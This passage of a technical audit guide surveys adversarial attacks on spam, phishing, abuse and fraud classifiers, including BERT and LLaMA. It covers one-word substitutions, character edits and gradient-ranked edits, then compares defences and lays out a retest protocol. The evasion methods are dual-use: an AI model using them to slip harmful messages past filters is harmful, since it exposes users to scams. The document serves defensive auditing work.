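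That 6% probably makes the filter look better than it is, because the search didn't run the spelling correction while choosing its edits. A search that did could keep only the misspellings the software fails to repair. Word substitution replaces one correctly spelled word with another, which would leave the software nothing to correct, so it is especially important to test on filters with spelling correction.

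Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, tested networks that read an email one character at a time, up to 1,500 characters. They combined 11 public collections, which held about 228,000 emails before deduplication, and used DeepWordBug's edits to alter 10% of the characters in phishing emails. The accuracy of CharGRU, their best network, fell from 97.7% to 96.0%, and that of CharBiLSTM fell from 96.6% to 96.0%. If the test also included the unedited legitimate emails, about half of the data, the loss on phishing alone was roughly twice as large but still small.

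The figures for the third network, CharCNN, are inconsistent. Its accuracy on unedited email is 93.7%, but its recall, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size, is 75.8%. These measures are mathematically the same, so at least one figure is wrong. This mistake may also explain why the network's accuracy fell under attack while its F1 score, another summary of its errors, rose.

Chiper and Ionescu also compared CharGRU with LLaMA 3.2, a general language model, on 1,000 edited emails. CharGRU classified 94.9% correctly and LLaMA 76.8%. The comparison favours CharGRU because it had trained on thousands of similarly edited emails, while LLaMA was given only a few examples in its instructions.

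Chiper and Ionescu cite a 2023 study by Gholampour and Verma on word substitution in phishing emails. Gholampour and Verma attacked several language models with four programs, three of which replace words. In some cases, the models misclassified more than 70% of the emails.

### Abuse and misinformation

Research on abuse filters began with deliberate misspelling. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took sample phrases from the service's own demonstration page and repeated a letter or put punctuation inside the insulting word. The toxicity scores fell to the level of harmless phrases. Adding "not" to an insult could leave the score high even though the phrase had become harmless. The researchers edited only a handful of phrases by hand, so they showed that both kinds of error occur but did not measure how common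 they are. Gil and colleagues later reported a rate, but for an attack that changes characters rather than words.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers in *All You Need is "Love"* and attacked them by adding typing errors, changing the spacing and inserting innocent words. All seven were vulnerable, and a combination of these edits also worked against Perspective. Character-based classifiers were more resistant than word-based ones, which fits Chiper and Ionescu's results for phishing. Xu and colleagues provide the best available figures on single-word substitution, and their BERT classifier was weakest on hate speech.

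*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a common test for misinformation classifiers. It covers four tasks: fact checking and the detection of one-sided news, propaganda and rumours. BODEGA scores an attack by multiplying three measures: whether the label changed, how much of the meaning survived, and how similar the spelling is to the original. An attack that flips every label but ruins the text therefore scores poorly. Newer and larger models were often easier to fool than older ones, with attacks up to 27% more successful on Gemma, a Google language model, than on BERT. An auditor therefore can't assume that a larger model will be more robust than the old filter it replaces.

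The combined score is convenient for ranking attack programs but less useful to the owner of a filter. A score of 0.5 could mean that the filter's verdict changes on half the messages with their meaning intact, or on all of them with about half the meaning lost. An audit report that uses the score should also list its three parts separately.

### Scams and payments

Very few studies test filters for fraud in the narrow sense. In *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) compiled original and adversarial versions of scam messages, labelled by type of scam. Language models had high error rates when classifying the adversarial versions. The collection is a useful source of test messages, but the study measures how well models classify prepared rewrites, not how many messages can be made to change classification by replacing one word.

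*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients, but on payments rather than text. A bank can treat a customer's history as a sentence in which each payment is a word that combines a merchant type and an amount. Some of the attacks use a gradient from a surrogate model to choose new payments to add to the end of the history. A couple of added payments were often enough to change the model's output. Adding payments is more realistic than replacing them, since a customer can buy something new but can't change a past purchase. The validity rules would also differ from those for text, because every added payment costs money.

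Kulal and colleagues describe two studies that used gradients to evade spam filters. One computed changes to an email's numerical features, translated them back into words to add, and got past conventional filters more than 90% of the time. The other used gradients to choose harmless-looking synonyms and lowered the accuracy of neural spam filters by over 15%. The second method is the closest published one to the audit described here, but the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how many of the edited messages still worked as spam. None of the studies in this comparison ranked one-word substitutions by gradient on a fraud filter and then had people check the substitutions that changed the filter's decision.

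### What can be compared

Published results for DeepWordBug vary widely. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, its inventors lowered accuracy on Enron spam from 99% to 40%. Kulal and colleagues used it to fool logistic regression on 97% of phishing emails, while Chiper and Ionescu lowered CharGRU's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Besides using different filters, the tests differed in their limits on editing, how the programs chose what to edit, and the measure of success.

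The same test can give results that differ several-fold depending on the measure used. Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 scams and correctly passes 980 of 1,000 legitimate messages, and a word-substitution search then gets 180 of the 900 caught scams past the filter.

| Measure | Before | After | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | – | 180 of 900 | 20% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
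| Accuracy, half the messages scams | 94% | 85% | 9 points |
| Accuracy, 1% of messages scams | 97.9% | 97.7% | 0.2 points |

All four rows describe the same 180 flips. An auditor can convert between the rows if a paper gives the number of messages in each class and the errors before and after editing. The conversion can't correct for invalid flips or a weak search, and it can't make a filter trained on similar messages comparable with one that wasn't.

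Running the audit's own search on a public filter gives a more reliable comparison. DistilBERT and the text-message collection that Hummel and colleagues used are both free to download, and training takes little time. Suppose the search finds valid one-word flips for 40% of the spam that this filter catches and, under the same rules, for 15% of the scams that a bank's filter catches. Differences in the search or its limits can't explain that gap, but differences in the messages can, so the auditor should also test both filters on a shared set of public scam texts that neither was trained on.

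## Repairing the filter and testing it again

After an audit, the filter's developers have a list of flips. They usually repair the filter with adversarial training, which adds edited messages to the training data under their original labels, so that the filter learns to keep its verdict when a word changes. Blocking the listed messages would stop only those exact wordings.

Only valid flips should go into that data. In the toy filter, "lunch" takes 0.5 off the raw score, so "claim your refund today" passes if "lunch" replaces "refund". Suppose the developers add "claim your lunch today" to the training data as a scam, although it isn't one. The simplest way for the filter to flag it is to raise the value of "lunch" above 0. But then the filter also flags an honest canteen message, "your lunch refund today", which used to pass with a score of −0.5.

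### How adversarial training works

Developers train a filter on small batches of messages, adjusting its weights after each one. In adversarial training, they do the following with each batch.

1. Compute the gradient for each message with the filter's current weights, and rank the permitted substitutions.
2. Make the highest-ranked substitution and keep the message's original label.
3. Mix the edited messages with unedited ones.
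4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the whole mixture.
5. Take the next batch and rank again with the new weights.

Developers should repeat the ranking for each batch because edits that fooled the filter in one batch may not fool it in the next. An auditor's list is fixed, so training on it soon does little more to improve the filter. Developers should also edit some legitimate messages, because if the replacement words appear only in scams, the filter may learn to treat those words as signs of a scam.

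In 2017, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their character-by-character news classifier on stories edited using gradients. To save time, they computed one gradient per story and changed 20% of its characters at once. The success rate of their character attack fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and errors on unedited stories fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on edits from an attack that tried random characters lowered the success rate only to 95.63%, so choosing the edits by gradient made a large difference.

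The attack still worked on more than two-thirds of the stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed this mainly to testing with beam search, which was stronger than the quick edits they used for training. Any developer has the same problem, because training needs new edits for every batch and so requires a fast search, while an attacker can spend minutes on one message. In 2021, Yoo and Qi introduced A2T, a gradient-based attack fast enough to use during training.

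### SP-Defense

Xu and colleagues designed SP-Defense to protect a classifier against one-word changes. It adds three kinds of edited text, each with one word replaced:

- Random edits put a random vocabulary word at a random position.
- Gradient edits make the substitution with the lowest estimated probability of the correct label, using the unmasked estimate.
- Special-word edits insert a word that is at least 2.7 times as frequent in texts with another label. For a scam, that might be "meeting". These words come from the training texts, so they can include words outside the classifier's own vocabulary, which the other two kinds of edit never use.

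Xu and colleagues trained finished classifiers for another 20,000 batches of 32 texts. Half of each batch were gradient edits, and the rest were a random mix of unedited text, random edits and special-word edits. They then attacked the classifiers with SP-Attack and compared the results with A2T and with random edits alone. The table gives the average fall in attack success over their four data sets, in percentage points.

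| Training | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits only | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| A2T | 15.4 | 4.7 |
| SP-Defense | 30.4 | 21.2 |

SP-Defense is clearly the best of the three on average, but the results differ greatly between data sets. The next table shows the results for BERT. The last two columns give the share of flipping message-word pairs that the training removed, calculated from ρ before and after.

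| Texts | Attack success before | Attack success after | Flips removed, training texts | Flips removed, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 82.7% | 33.7% | 69% | 40% |
| Film reviews | 93.5% | 61.8% | 99% | 26% |
| Shorter film reviews | 82.1% | 68.8% | 60% | 17% |
| Hate-speech texts | 92.1% | 64.4% | 88% | 74% |

On film reviews, ρ reached 99.8% on the training data but rose only from 77.2% to 83.1% on new reviews. The classifier had learned to resist edits mainly to the reviews it trained on. A developer who measured only those reviews would think the problem was solved, even though 61.8% of attacks on new reviews still succeeded. The hate-speech classifier improved almost as much on new texts as on its training texts, which looks more like a real repair, but the attack still worked on 64.4% of texts.

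A ρ of 99.8% may not even be desirable. SP-Defense keeps the original label even when the word it inserts reverses the meaning. If almost no word can change a classifier's label, the classifier will therefore be wrong about some edited reviews. In a fraud filter, the same problem would produce false alarms, so the auditor should also test scams that a one-word change has made harmless, to see whether the repaired filter still flags them.

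On the longer film reviews, DistilBERT didn't improve. Attack success was 73.2% before SP-Defense and 73.4% after it, and it rose to 88.8% with A2T and 92.2% with random edits. All three methods may have failed, but the starting figure also looks suspiciously low. Attack success against the other seven untreated classifiers ranged from 82.1% to 94.2%, and this one had a lower ρ on new texts than most of them. If 73.2% was too low, SP-Defense helped more here than it appears.

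SP-Defense lowered accuracy on unedited text by at most 1.3 points. In 20 of 24 tests, it also lowered the success of older attacks that can change several words, even though the training had not included those attacks.

### Attacks left out of training

Salman and colleagues edited a tenth of their spam with every attack in their study, added the results to the training data and retrained their BERT classifier. Its detection of spam with look-alike letters rose from 41.3% to 99.5%, and of spam with replaced words from 97.2% to 98.9%. They then trained another copy on just two kinds of edit, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on the other seven to see more directly whether training against some attacks protects against others.

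This copy detected 99.2% of spam with replaced words and 79.7% of spam with look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues conclude that protection transfers almost completely between similar edits and much less well to edits that work differently. Their evidence for the first half is weak because the original classifier already caught between 94% and 97% of spam with visible edits, which left little to improve. Look-alike letters were the hardest test, and training on the other two edits closed about two-thirds of the gap.

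Salman and colleagues write in their methods section that the training examples came from the test set, but in their results sections that they came from the training set. The results sections are probably right, because for the two-edit experiment they add that no example came from the messages set aside for attacks. If the examples did come from the test set, about a tenth of the messages set aside for attacks would also have been in the training data. That overlap could explain at most 10 points of any gain, so it could account for all of the gain for replaced words, which was under 10 points, but only a small part of the 58-point gain for look-alike letters.

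A more serious limit is that the retest of the fully trained classifier reused edits found before the repair. The retest shows that the classifier now resists those edits, but a new search might have found others that fool it.

### Ensembles and their false positives

An ensemble runs several filters on each message and combines their votes, since a word substitution that flips one filter's decision often fails on another. Salman and colleagues combined BERT with an LSTM and fastText, a simpler model that uses fragments of words, and tried three voting rules. They report false positives only for the rule that flags a message if any model does.

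The models' individual false-positive rates, 0.30% for BERT, 0.34% for fastText and 2.90% for the LSTM, limit the rates of the other rules. If all three must agree, the ensemble can't flag more legitimate messages than BERT does alone. A majority of two always includes BERT or fastText, so its rate can't exceed 0.30% + 0.34% = 0.64%. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first three columns show how much spam each filter detected.

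| Filter | Unedited spam | Words replaced | Look-alike letters | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 99.0 | 97.2 | 41.3 | 0.30 |
| BERT trained on all edits | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 0.82 |
| Three models, any one flags | 99.7 | 98.2 | 83.4 | 2.86 |
| Three models, majority | 99.2 | 88.0 | 45.4 | at most 0.64 |
| Three models, all agree | 90.8 | 54.3 | 18.4 | at most 0.30 |
| Any one flags, with BERT trained on two edits | 99.7 | 99.2 | 88.6 | 2.94 |

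The ensembles offer little advantage over BERT alone against replaced words. Flagging a message when any one model votes to flag it gains only one point over BERT alone and produces nearly ten times as many false positives. The majority rule does worse than BERT alone because the two weaker models can outvote it. Salman and colleagues recommend majority or unanimous voting for banking and login-code messages, but BERT alone seems the better choice there, judging by their figures. The any-vote rule helps much more against look-alike letters, including for a classifier that has never trained on them.

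Salman and colleagues also calculate that if 5% of messages are spam, about one in seven messages flagged by the fully trained BERT classifier is legitimate. The same formula gives more than one in three for the ensemble in the last row.

Larger ensembles have even higher false-positive rates. Salman and colleagues report 11.26% for five models under the any-vote rule. But the five models' individual rates add up to only 5.64%, and an ensemble can't raise more false alarms under this rule than its members do in total. The 2.86% for three models is also slightly below the LSTM's own 2.90%, which is impossible under this rule if the models and messages are the same. Perhaps the ensembles used different versions of the models. In any case, an owner should measure false positives on the complete ensemble.

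### Catching edits as messages arrive

The filter's owner can add a second program to detect edited texts instead of retraining the filter. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, rank the words of a text by the size of their gradients, mask the top 20 one at a time, and measure how far each mask moves the model's numerical representation of the whole text. On average, the representations of edited texts moved about twice as far as those of unedited ones. A small neural network then uses the pattern of movements and gradients to classify the text as edited or unedited.

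Tuck and Verma tested this method on news stories and reviews, with two language models and three attacks. The method classified 86% to 92% of texts correctly against TextFooler, 90% to 97% against DeepWordBug, which changes letters, and 76% to 87% against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words.

The detector can also fail on attacks it wasn't trained on. When Tuck and Verma trained it on DeepWordBug's edits and tested it on BERT-Attack's, its F1 score fell from 0.943 to 0.649. Labeling every text "edited" would score 0.667 on a test with equal numbers of edited and unedited texts, if F1 is calculated for the edited class.

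All the edited texts in these tests had fooled the model, so many were probably close to its threshold. Masking random words also changed the model's output almost twice as much for edited texts as for unedited ones, so the instability may extend beyond the edited words. The detector was still more accurate when the words were chosen by gradient, averaging 88.5% over all 18 combinations, against 77.5% with random words. An ordinary message near the threshold might look equally unstable and set off a false alarm. The tests also didn't include an attacker who searches for edits that fool both the model and the detector.

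Even at 88.5% accuracy, the detector misclassifies 11.5% of texts. If its error rate were the same on ordinary messages, it would wrongly flag 115,000 of every million. That is far too many to block, but the detector's output could still be used as one signal among several.

Text normalisation undoes edits before the filter reads the message. Kulal and colleagues use software that corrects misspellings of up to two character edits and splits words that a sender has run together. They apply the same steps to the training emails, so the model learns from text in the form it will later receive. A filter can also convert look-alike letters to ordinary ones and remove invisible characters. Deleting the look-alike letters instead would damage the words the filter needs. Spelling correction can help, but it may change the name of a small firm or an unfamiliar customer into a common word.

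RETVec, a text encoder from Google, computes each word's embedding (its numerical representation) from the word's characters instead of looking the word up in a dictionary. It is trained to give misspelled words embeddings close to those of the originals, so the filter should receive similar input for "refnud" and "refund".

Like spelling correction, RETVec does little against correctly spelled replacement words. A filter owner who installs either may see character attacks fail while the flip rate for replaced words stays the same.

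### A retest protocol

The retest should use the same validity rules as the original audit, so that a change in the flip rate reflects the repair.

1. Use fresh messages, with no variants of templates that the developers have seen, and run the same search on the old filter and the repaired one. If the owner can share some training messages, measuring ρ on those as well would expose the kind of gap that Xu and colleagues found on film reviews.

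2. Include an attack that the developers did not use in training. If they trained on gradient-ranked substitutions, the auditor could have a language model propose the replacements, or copy rewordings from scams that customers have reported. The report should give this attack's flip rate separately.

3. Make the search adapt to the repair. The auditor recomputes the gradient with the new weights and sends each candidate through the whole system, including any spelling correction, edit detector or vote. Only a message that gets past all of them counts as a flip. Against an ensemble that flags on any one vote, the search should try to lower the score of whichever model is most suspicious. It should also test more candidates per message than the search used in training.

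4. Measure false positives at the threshold the owner will use. A repair that raises every score will catch more reworded scams, but so would lowering the old filter's threshold. To tell the two apart, the auditor can set the repaired filter's threshold so that it blocks the same share of legitimate messages as before, and then compare the flip rates.

A small rise in false positives can outweigh the benefit of a repair. Suppose a filter handles a million legitimate messages a day, and the repair raises its false-positive rate by 0.5 percentage points. It will then block 5,000 more legitimate messages a day. Suppose the filter also receives 10,000 scams a day, and 5% of them, or 500, get through because of a changed word. If the repair stops half of those, it catches 250 more scams a day, which is one for every 20 additional legitimate messages it blocks.

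These numbers are realistic. When Salman and colleagues retrained BERT on all their edits, its false-positive rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%, which would mean 5,200 more legitimate messages blocked a day at this volume. It also missed more unedited spam, 1.34% compared with 1.06% before.

Detecting such a rise takes a large sample of legitimate messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.3% to 0.8%, an auditor would need about 3,400 messages for each version of the filter, or fewer if both versions classify the same messages. With only 500, the auditor would expect one or two false alarms before the repair and four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
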